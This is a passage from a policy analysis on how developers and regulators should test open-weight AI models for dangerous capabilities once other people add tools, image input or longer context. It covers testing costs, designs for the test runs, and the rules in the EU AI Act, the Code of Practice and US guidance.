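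Testing a retrofitted configuration doesn't remove the uncertainty either, because the score is again only a lower bound on what that combination, or a better-built one, could do. The evaluation group METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing modified versions of gpt-oss before release, and 7 of its 17 recommendations concerned elicitation. A developer that builds a poor image-reading version, sees no improvement and concludes that image input is harmless may be worse informed than one that never tried. The result is useful only if the developer also reports how well the retrofit works on ordinary tasks, so that readers can tell whether the added ability is harmless or just doesn't work properly.

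The remaining objection is cost. Casper and colleagues warn that tests involving modification can be particularly hard to run at scale because fine-tuning takes computing power. But they are discussing how to evaluate the thousands of models that people have already shared, and a developer with one model to release would spend much less.

### How few developers meet the standard

The most direct attempt to turn this argument into a standard comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly developed around closed models, don't account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches, labelled PE1 to PE4, and systematically review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released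 from the start of 2025 to April 2026.

Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none. The paper's support for testing modified models isn't fully independent of the unlearning experiments and the list of open technical problems, because Casper, one of its four authors, also worked on both. Its count of the 37 families is still new evidence, and it suggests that developers seldom evaluate open models in ways suited to those models' particular risks.

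The headline figure is weaker evidence about retrofits. It combines four approaches, so it doesn't show how many developers tested a model with added tools, image input or a longer context. A model family can also fall short for reasons unrelated to retrofits, and outside reviewers may not know about tests that a developer kept private.

The rarity of retrofit testing also doesn't prove that developers ought to do it. A laboratory that publishes a weak model may have correctly decided that no plausible addition would make it dangerous. Two of the RAND authors, Paskov and Dev, also contributed to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which calls for evaluations that inform decisions without imposing an excessive burden. By that standard, a missing retrofit test is a serious gap for a model close to a danger threshold but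 a trivial one for a model far below it.

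## The case for testing in proportion to capability, and what the tests cost

A third position, between these two, is that the duty to test retrofits should grow as a model gets closer to the frontier. A university group that publishes a small model would do little or no extra testing. A developer about to publish the strongest open model in the world would first build and test several retrofitted configurations.

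Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) made an early case for tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, arguing that demonstrated safety should decide how openly a developer releases a model. They noted that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others, and it is hard to see why one rule should cover both. Their tiers set how open a release should be, but tiers can also set how much testing a developer does beforehand.

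### Lighter and heavier testing

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes that second route. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published it in 2026. They want developers to consider a "distribution of possible downstream model variants", not only the version they publish. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones. For a model that beats them, the framework calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. For one that matches them, it calls for standardised tests, and for one well below them, only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

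The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full, because the remaining risk from the model and its likely modifications is broadly acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, where the model has crossed a line that Concordia AI and Z.AI consider unacceptable, the developer suspends the release. They also set lower risk thresholds for open models than for closed ones, since a capability that a company can contain on its own servers may be too dangerous to release openly.

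Developers should also re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, architecture, tool use, agent abilities or release mode. Testing only those parts saves them from repeating every test for each new version.

The framework has little on retrofits. Its list of modifications for worst-case analysis includes fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), but not added image input or a longer context. Tool use is among the reasons to re-test, but the developer must do the re-testing and may never learn that a stranger has connected the model to a terminal. A developer could follow the whole framework, fine-tune a text model as an attacker would, and never attach an image encoder to it. Concordia AI and Z.AI also don't give a number for "well below" the frontier.

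### Is an image-encoder test proportionate?

Mougan and colleagues use a more exact way to decide whether a particular test is worth demanding, taken from EU law, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test gives enough information about the risk. A necessary one has no cheaper or less intrusive alternative that works equally well. A balanced one doesn't impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit.

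Suppose a regulator wants the developer of a text-only model to attach an image encoder and test whether the combined model can help with dangerous laboratory work.

Mougan and colleagues judge an evaluation's suitability by whether it is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. Testing a model with an added image encoder is realistic, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave gpt-oss-20b image input within a month of its release. Sensitivity is harder to establish, because the developer must first show that the encoder works on ordinary pictures. The test is specific only if its questions depend on the pictures. If the model scores just as well without them, the developer has measured its knowledge of text again. Rigour requires enough questions and repeated runs to separate a real gain from noise.

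Developers may not need to train an image encoder to run this test. Experts could describe each picture in words and give the descriptions to the text model. If the model does badly even then, adding an encoder probably won't help, though an expert may leave out a detail that a good encoder would pick up. If the model does well, the developer has a reason to train an encoder and test with it, since the descriptions may have included some of the expert's own interpretation.

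Whether the testing burden is justified depends on the model and on who releases it. Mougan and colleagues count open release as an early sign of risk, and they weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity. They also consider how far the developer created its own constraints, which would presumably include a launch date it chose freely. An encoder test would reveal very little about a model far below every threshold, but requiring one looks proportionate for a model that is just below a threshold and has done well with written descriptions.

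Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying. Their example is finding unknown flaws in open-source software, where HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, so a regulator might require more realistic tests, such as BountyBench or CyberGym, only when there are signs of higher risk.

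That reasoning works because the screening test is easier than the real task. With retrofits, the screening test can be harder, because the model takes it without the search tool or the encoder. A screening test for retrofits should therefore give the model whatever the retrofit would provide, such as the relevant documents or a description of the image.

### What the tests cost

The main burdens of testing are engineering, computing, grading and delay. Developers seldom publish figures on any of these for dangerous capability evaluations, so most available figures come from tests of general ability.

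For a simple retrofit, engineering probably costs more than computing. LLaVA's recipe for adding image input took at most 112 GPU-hours, which comes to $280 at $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses for a faster chip. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on AI research tasks, counts the experts' salary at $119 an hour. At that rate, an engineer who spends two weeks fitting and debugging an encoder costs about $9,500. AI agents may reduce this cost. An average attempt at the *TasteVal* tasks cost $9,123 with a human expert and $282 with the best AI model, though the AI model's attempt wasn't necessarily as good.

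Engineers may also need new test material. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

The cost of computing varies widely. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 task attempts in total. That averages $494 for one model on one benchmark, but a single run of GAIA, a test for general assistants, could cost from $7.80 to $2,829. Another project found that costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how it configured the agent. Repeating every test eight times to get statistically credible results would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000.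 A developer that runs its own model on its own chips should pay less, since many of these figures are based on the retail prices of closed models.

Retrofits tend to make testing more expensive. A long context means more text to process for every question, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one long-context benchmark whose makers spent $5,000 on GPT-4 alone. Tools let a model work for much longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens per task. On a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising a limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million can multiply the bill by up to 20. Keeping the lower limit saves money but gives only a lower bound on what the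 model can do. AISI also found, in work with the security company Irregular, that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cyber tests.

Evaluators can't save much by shortening these tests. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for written benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in how models rank, but the best published reductions for agent benchmarks are by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even the larger saving is of limited use near a danger threshold, where the developer needs an accurate score and not just a ranking.

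Multiple-choice questions cost nothing extra to grade, but longer answers need a judge. In PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce published AI research, grading one paper cost $66 with a small model as judge and about $830 with a larger one. Developers may want human specialists to grade biology answers. If a specialist cost the same $119 an hour and spent 20 minutes on each of 200 answers, grading one configuration would cost about $7,900. Unlike the engineer's work on an encoder, which is done once, grading must be repeated for each configuration, so seven would cost about $55,500.

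Of the burdens of testing, delay is the hardest to estimate. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it adopted 9 of the 17 it received. Fourteen business days would be long enough to train a simple projector but perhaps not to build a good vision model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators may get anything from no time before release to more than 20 business days. More time lets them design and debug their own tests, but it occupies the developer's staff and can disrupt the release schedule.

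Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how much delay a developer will accept. Z.AI issued its statement about the release on 14 August 2026, and Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that the company would publish an open-weight model, apparently the same one, on 28 August. Two weeks is short compared with the months it takes to develop such a model, though testing before the statement may have made the total delay longer.

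The total is not trivial for a leading developer. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year. The talk also describes how quickly a capability gets cheaper to use once the best models have it. An upgrade that most attackers cannot afford at release may therefore be affordable a year later, when the weights are still public.

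### From 192 runs to 21

Combinations can make the bill much larger. Take six optional retrofits, for example a web browser, a terminal, document search, image input, a longer context and a planning scaffold. Each is either present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations, including the shipped one. Testing all of them in biology, chemistry and cyberattack takes

64 × 3 = 192 runs

where one run puts one configuration through the tests for one field.

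A much shorter design starts with everything attached and then leaves out one retrofit at a time. This gives one full configuration and six partial ones:

(1 + 6) × 3 = 21 runs

If the full configuration scores 60 and the version without the terminal scores 42, the terminal adds 18 points when everything else is present.

The table prices several designs at $494 a run, the average from the agent leaderboard. It leaves out engineering and grading costs. Dangerous capability evaluations with large token budgets could cost many times more.

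| Design | Configurations | Runs | Each run once | Each run eight times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything attached | 1 | 3 | $1,500 | $12,000 |
| Also leaving out each retrofit | 7 | 21 | $10,000 | $83,000 |
| Also leaving out each pair | 22 | 66 | $33,000 | $261,000 |
| Every combination | 64 | 192 | $95,000 | $759,000 |

The 21-run design doesn't include the shipped configuration, so a developer needs three more runs to measure how much the retrofits add in total.

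Removing one upgrade at a time also misses the value of upgrades that can replace each other. Suppose a model scores 60 with every upgrade, and still scores 60 when either the browser or document search is removed, because it can find the same papers with the other. Each tool then appears to add nothing. The score might fall to 35 with both removed, but only a test that removes both would show this.

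The design also assumes that a model with every addition attached performs at or near its best, which may be false. A model with six additions may choose the wrong tool or fill its context with useless results. In an example Hugging Face gives from GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% at a cost of $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. Leaving out one addition at a time will reveal the problem if a single addition is lowering the score. If two are, the developer may never see the model's best result and could miss the dangerous configuration, which might be a model with only a terminal.

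Finally, a high score for the full configuration doesn't show how few retrofits an attacker would need. Few people will assemble all six and get them working together, but many could add one or two. A developer whose full configuration crosses a threshold therefore has to test smaller combinations before it can judge how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one.

A developer could sensibly start with the three runs that have all the retrofits attached. If the retrofits clearly work and the scores are still far below the thresholds, it can probably stop there. Otherwise it can carry out the other 18 runs and test pairs of retrofits that seem likely to do the same job.

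### Who decides which tier a model is in

People who want more testing can object that tiered testing is circular. The developer tests retrofits only if its model is close to a danger threshold, but how close the model really is depends on what the retrofits would add. The developer can safely skip the tests for models that score more than a set margin below the threshold only if no realistic retrofit adds more than that margin. Someone therefore has to measure what retrofits add before anyone can choose the margin.

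This circularity isn't a problem, because the measurements can come from other models. If the developers of the strongest models test retrofits and publish the gains, everyone else can use those figures to set a margin. But a margin based on last year's models might be too small. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, and the same could be true of tools.

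Setting tiers by comparing models with the frontier creates a separate problem, because a model can be well below the frontier but already above the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50, the best closed model scores 90 and a new open model scores 60, the open model would qualify for simplified evaluation under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It should still fall in the red zone, since the red lines don't depend on what competitors have released, but simplified evaluation might not reveal that it had crossed one. Setting tiers by distance from the danger threshold would be safer.

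Companies currently apply such thresholds unevenly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how this makes it hard for regulators and users to understand the risks and developers' choices. A developer that can choose its own tier, threshold and tests has a lot of room to decide that little testing is needed.

Opponents object that small developers may not be able to afford even the reduced testing. OpenAI's 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $5.3 million at $2.50 each, and the 21-run design with eight repeats would add about 1.6% to that computing cost. By contrast, the overnight extension of Llama 3's context took 64 GPU-hours, or $160 at the same rate. Even three test runs at the average price would cost nine times as much as that extension. *The Price of Progress* describes rising evaluation prices as a strain on small academic groups, especially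 when a study needs several models or benchmarks.

Tiers spare most of these groups, whose models are far from dangerous, but they don't help a small team with a very capable model. Mougan and colleagues would let a regulator take the team's limited means into account, but the model could do the same harm whoever trained it. Either someone else pays for the tests or the team delays publishing the weights.

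### Sharing the tests

A public institute or non-profit could pay for the tests and also run them more cheaply. It could keep a tested image encoder, a terminal and a set of scaffolds ready to fit to new models, so that each developer wouldn't have to build its own. The equipment would still need some adjustment for different models. Casper and colleagues want infrastructure for evaluating published open models at scale, and much of the same equipment could be used for tests before release.

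Evaluators could also save money by sharing test results instead of repeating each other's tests. Hugging Face promotes a shared format for complete test records and estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. Records from dangerous capability evaluations are harder to share because they may contain dangerous answers. Vetted organisations could exchange these records privately and publish only the test designs and scores.

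Open-weight models are unusually well suited to outside testing. Companies with closed models worry that evaluators with deep access could leak the weights or trade secrets. A developer that plans to publish its weights soon has less to lose, although a leak would prevent it from changing its mind about the release. Evaluators who have the weights can attach their own encoder and run the model on their own machines. Axios reports that evaluators of unreleased models often share a single connection with a usage cap, which limits how much they can test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full access, including fine-tuning, might suit cases where a release decision depends on the results.

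Public testing of open models tends to come too late to affect that decision. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, after the weights were out. The US government's voluntary safety review for new models apparently excludes open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026). Private evaluators can do some of the testing before release, but only with developers' permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", which gives them a reason not to press a company for expensive tests it would rather skip.

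## What the EU's rules ask of the original developer and of later modifiers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for serious risks, even if they publish the weights. The Act doesn't specify which versions of a model a developer has to test. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice and in the European Commission's guidelines on how it interprets the law.

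### Which models the rules cover

The Act's duties fall on a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, even if the model is free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository that people in the EU can download from counts as putting it on the EU market.

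The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties.

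The Act requires providers to test for dangerous capabilities only when a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's answers to common questions explain that the provider must then evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests, and address risks that may come from its development, release or use. Open models with systemic risk get no exemption.

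The threshold of 10²⁵ operations misses some important open models. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model was probably below the threshold. Operations used to generate private training data also count and could raise the total. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the larger model's training doesn't count, so a small model can become very capable without coming near the threshold. Unless a model below the threshold matches the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it, the Act doesn't require its developer to test for dangerous capabilities, with or without retrofits.

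A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is still less capable than the most advanced ones. In paragraph 35 of the guidelines, the Commission strongly advises such providers to submit any information relevant to the model's capabilities, including its input and output modalities, expected tool use and expected context length. These correspond to the three common retrofits. For an open model, "expected" tool use should presumably include tools that other people are likely to add.

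If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again after any substantial change in the facts behind the decision. The guidelines don't limit this to the provider's own changes, so a capable image-reading version built by someone else might require a new notification. Safeguards don't help the provider's argument, because the Commission won't exclude a model on the grounds that it refuses harmful requests.

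### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) describes how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but this isn't conclusive proof.

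Companies that haven't signed the Code have to show in some other way that they comply with the EU's rules. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

Many of the companies behind the strongest open models haven't signed the Code of Practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have published open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and Z.AI were not listed. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta had refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation. All of these companies must still obey the Act if they put a model with systemic risk on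 the EU market.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

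Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's first formal requests, which it sent on 24 August with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) reported in October that the procedural rules for fines were still in draft.

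Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. Verification should be easier for open models, since the AI Office can download one and repeat a test, though only after release.

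The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, mainly concerns other matters. The law firm Cooley lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and clarifications of scope. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group made both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This doesn't cover a programmer who builds on another company's open model.

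The European Commission has also begun to publish material on how to read the Code. In October 2026 it issued *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of who inside a company should answer for systemic risk. The analysis doesn't address how far evaluators should upgrade a model before testing it, so developers have to work that out from the Code's wording.

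### Tools are covered more clearly than images

Signatories make firm commitments, but most of these contain a term that they have to interpret for themselves.

| Part of the Code | What signatories commit to | What they have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure 3.2 | State-of-the-art tests in the modalities relevant to the risk | Which modalities are relevant |
| Appendix 3.2 | Matching misusers' skill and the expected use of the model | Who the misusers are and which other models are similar |
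| Measure 4.1 | A safety margin | How large it should be |
| Measure 7.6 | Updating the risk report when its reasoning no longer holds | Which changes are serious enough |
| Appendix 2.2 | Comparing a model with a safe one before claiming an exemption | Which gains are too small to matter |
| Appendix 3.4 | Enough time for evaluators | How much is enough for a given test |

Recital (b), one of the principles at the front of the chapter, gives the clearest general support for assessing more than the configuration the developer releases. Signatories accept that a risk assessment should cover the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. A terminal and a planning scaffold are software around the model. A recital guides how the commitments are read but isn't one itself. However, signatories also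 agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

Appendix 3.2 applies the principle to elicitation. Evaluators must use techniques that minimise the risk of understating what a model can do, such as adding tools and scaffolds, allowing more computing power and fine-tuning. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios. They must also match the context in which people are expected to use the model, including by giving it equivalent tools. Samwald and colleagues name two kinds of evidence for that context: integrations that the developer has planned or considered, and integrations already in use for similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

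That last condition is much stricter for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that publishes weights can't block others from connecting a tool and so can't exclude that use. For example, if the developer of the text-only model finished in March knows that people connect comparable models to terminals, it has to test its own model with a terminal, even if it doesn't plan to supply one. The Code therefore comes close to requiring developers to test open models with the common tools that others add later.

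Image input is a harder case, but there is support for attaching an image encoder before release. Under Measure 3.2, signatories test in the modalities relevant to the *risk*, and photographs are relevant to laboratory work. The Code also lists the ability to process several modalities, along with tool use, among the possible sources of systemic risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory gave gpt-oss-20b image input in August 2025, and a developer in March 2026 could have known this.

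However, Appendix 3.2 refers to integrating a model into a system, and its examples are scaffolds and tools. Adding an image encoder and retraining the weights changes the model itself. Measure 3.2 also concerns "the model's capabilities", and a text-only model can't process images. A developer that tested a text-only model with tools but without an encoder would therefore have a reasonable defence, though a weaker one if someone had already published a good encoder for a similar model and misusers could easily copy the method.

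The Code doesn't name longer context as a technique, but evaluators are supposed to adjust the computing power a model uses during a test, and long tasks with tools need enough context to hold the tools' results. If people commonly run similar models with 128,000 tokens of context, testing at 32,000 probably wouldn't match the expected use.

The glossary widens the scope a little. A reference to a model generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. The glossary also mentions versions with different tools and defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else, so a popular version made by an outsider could arguably count. But it leaves unclear whether a developer is responsible for versions it didn't make, and a developer could hardly have tested a version that didn't exist before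 release.

### How skilled a misuser to assume

How much evaluators should upgrade a model for testing depends largely on the misusers the developer describes in its risk scenarios. Evaluators might need little more than good prompts and ready-made tools to match the skill of a novice working alone, but they should fine-tune the model, and perhaps add an encoder, to match a small team of engineers.

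The Code requires developers to protect unreleased weights from attackers that include groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft. It sets no such standard for people who download a model and upgrade it. The difference is odd for open models, because protection against theft ends when the developer publishes the weights, which is also when others can start upgrading the model.

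A developer can therefore reduce its testing by assuming less capable misusers. Meta, for instance, assumed in its report on Code World Model that a malicious user wasn't an expert in developing language models. A signatory could write the same assumption into its scenarios, but it would have to defend them to the AI Office and explain why a novice couldn't download an expert's work.

### Margins and updates after release

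The Code's other way of dealing with later upgrades is a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires a margin that accounts for weak elicitation, safeguards that people may remove and capability improvements after the assessment. The measure doesn't give a figure or a method for choosing one. A developer that never builds an image-reading version could still comply by leaving room for what image input might add, if it had evidence of how much that would be.

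The developer must explain the margin to the AI Office in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model reaches the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the case for release would fail. For a text-only open model, one such condition might be someone attaching an encoder that works well on laboratory photographs. To write this down, the developer would have to consider the upgrade before release, even without testing it.

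Developers update the report if they have good reason to think their case for release no longer holds. Measure 7.6 lists examples of such reasons, including further training, access to additional tools, more computing power and new integrations into AI systems. Signatories also monitor their models after release, and Samwald and colleagues suggest watching software repositories and public forums. The developer of the March model might well discover the June version this way.

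If a risk becomes unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but they can't recall copies of an open model that others have already downloaded. The AI Office would still learn about the danger from the updated report, which might also improve the testing of the next model.

If the developer's own deliberate change triggers the update, however, the developer has to finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. This fits the Commission's guidelines, under which anything a provider does to a model after starting its main training run, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model's life. A developer that later adds image input can't present the result as a separate product, or avoid the duty by hiring a university to do the work. The extra training also counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold, so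 an upgrade could push a model over it.

### An exemption based on comparison

Signatories can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. They don't need outside evaluators, six-monthly report updates or a public summary of the Model Report. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
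2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, for example in architecture or access to tools, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

This resembles the marginal-risk argument and has the same weakness, since a retrofit may help one model more than another. The glossary defines "model" as a single version for these comparisons, so the benchmark scores of two text-only models wouldn't show whether a retrofit would help one of them more. The developer would have to catch that under the third condition, but that condition depends on what the developer already knows, which might give it a reason not to look.

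The exemption is narrower than Meta's comparison of Code World Model with its rivals. A company can use a competitor's model as the reference only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment and no good reason to think the reference model is itself too dangerous. Those conditions aren't met merely because the model's weights are public. A closed model also shouldn't easily serve as the reference for an open one, because the Code lists the way a developer releases a model as a source of risk.

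If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. If the developer's model is open, people could keep downloading it during that time.

### Time and resources for the tests

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, with at least 20 business days being appropriate for most risks and methods. This applies to both a company's own evaluators and outside ones. The figure is an example, so a developer can justify less time for a simple test and should allow more for a new method.

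Four working weeks might be too short to build a good image-reading version and then run the dangerous capability tests on it. But a developer can start work on the encoder earlier, while still training the main model.

Under the Code, evaluators should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, adequate computing power, and engineers who can fix refusals or software faults that lower the scores. Smaller companies can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. They still have to test their models, though some people want small developers to be exempt.

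### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another company's model takes on a provider's duties. In the guidelines, the Commission proposes a test based on training compute. If C is the number of operations used to train the original model and M the number used for the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

M > C / 3

A modifier who doesn't know C and can't estimate it uses a fallback value of a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the fallback is a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²).

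Take an open model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it well above the threshold for systemic risk. The line for a modifier is

5 × 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

An image adapter that takes 10²² operations to train uses about 1/1,700 of the threshold, and only about 1/330 of even the lower fallback value. The table compares some possible changes to this model.

| Change | Training compute | How far below the line |
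| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting a terminal or scaffold | none | no training to count |
| Image input by LLaVA's recipe | about 10²⁰ operations | more than 100,000 times |
| A heavier image adapter | 10²² operations | about 1,700 times |
| The same adapter, also counting an encoder that took 10²³ operations to train | 1.1 × 10²³ operations | about 150 times |

The LLaVA figure is an overestimate because it assumes that the chips ran at full speed for all 112 GPU-hours. The last row covers an uncertainty in the guidelines. The annex counts the compute used to train any ready-made weights built into a model towards that model's total, but it isn't clear whether the one-third test counts it too. This makes no difference for an encoder of this size, but it could matter for someone who merges two large language models.

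Even a serious laboratory would struggle to reach the threshold by upgrading an existing model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so someone who retrains a whole model crosses the threshold only after using more than a third as much data as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its image-reading models on roughly 250 billion tokens, a twentieth of that amount.

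The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, since the same change takes more computing power on a larger model. It expects few modifiers to meet the threshold at present. In its answers to common questions, it presents this as an advantage, because most people can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The Commission may revise the approach.

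That is a good reason to exempt a student who fine-tunes a chatbot, but training compute is still a poor measure of what a retrofit adds. Giving a model a terminal requires no training and may let it carry out attacks that it could previously only describe, while a large training run might only improve its Finnish. The Commission's main test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of this. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In principle, the Commission could treat a dangerous modification that uses little compute as significant, but a modifier reading the guidelines today would have little reason to expect that.

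### Who would have had to test the June model

Even if the model from March had systemic risk, neither the university group that added image input in April nor the programmer who added a terminal in May would have had to test for dangerous capabilities. The group would be far below the one-third line. It might be outside the Act altogether, since the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The programmer did no training, and so built an AI system around the model without becoming a provider of the model. The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules.

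That leaves the original developer, who has to consider foreseeable additions before release. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk. But the developer may not foresee the effects of every smaller modification either. Nobody else has a duty to assess those, so any that the developer overlooks may reach the public untested.

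If a modification crosses the threshold and the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties that come with systemic risk, including evaluation. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released.

In one case, a firm can become responsible for a model without training anything. If a developer clearly excludes the EU when it releases a model, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The firm would have to evaluate a model it didn't make, perhaps without the original training records or a helpful-only version. The original developer would have no duty under the Act to test any version of the model, even though the weights would remain available for download in the rest of the world.

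## What United States guidance and law ask

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test open-weight models for dangerous capabilities, with or without the upgrades others might add. Federal agencies have written voluntary guidance, some of which directly addresses modification after release. States have set the binding rules, which mostly require large developers to publish how they assess risk.

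### Models that someone could easily modify

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined the term "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model could therefore meet the definition even if it scored low on those tasks as released. The definition also covered models with technical protections against unsafe use.

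The order didn't define "easily". Connecting a model to a terminal is easy by almost any standard, but training it on 250 billion tokens to add image input, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did, is not. The size limit also excluded small models such as the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

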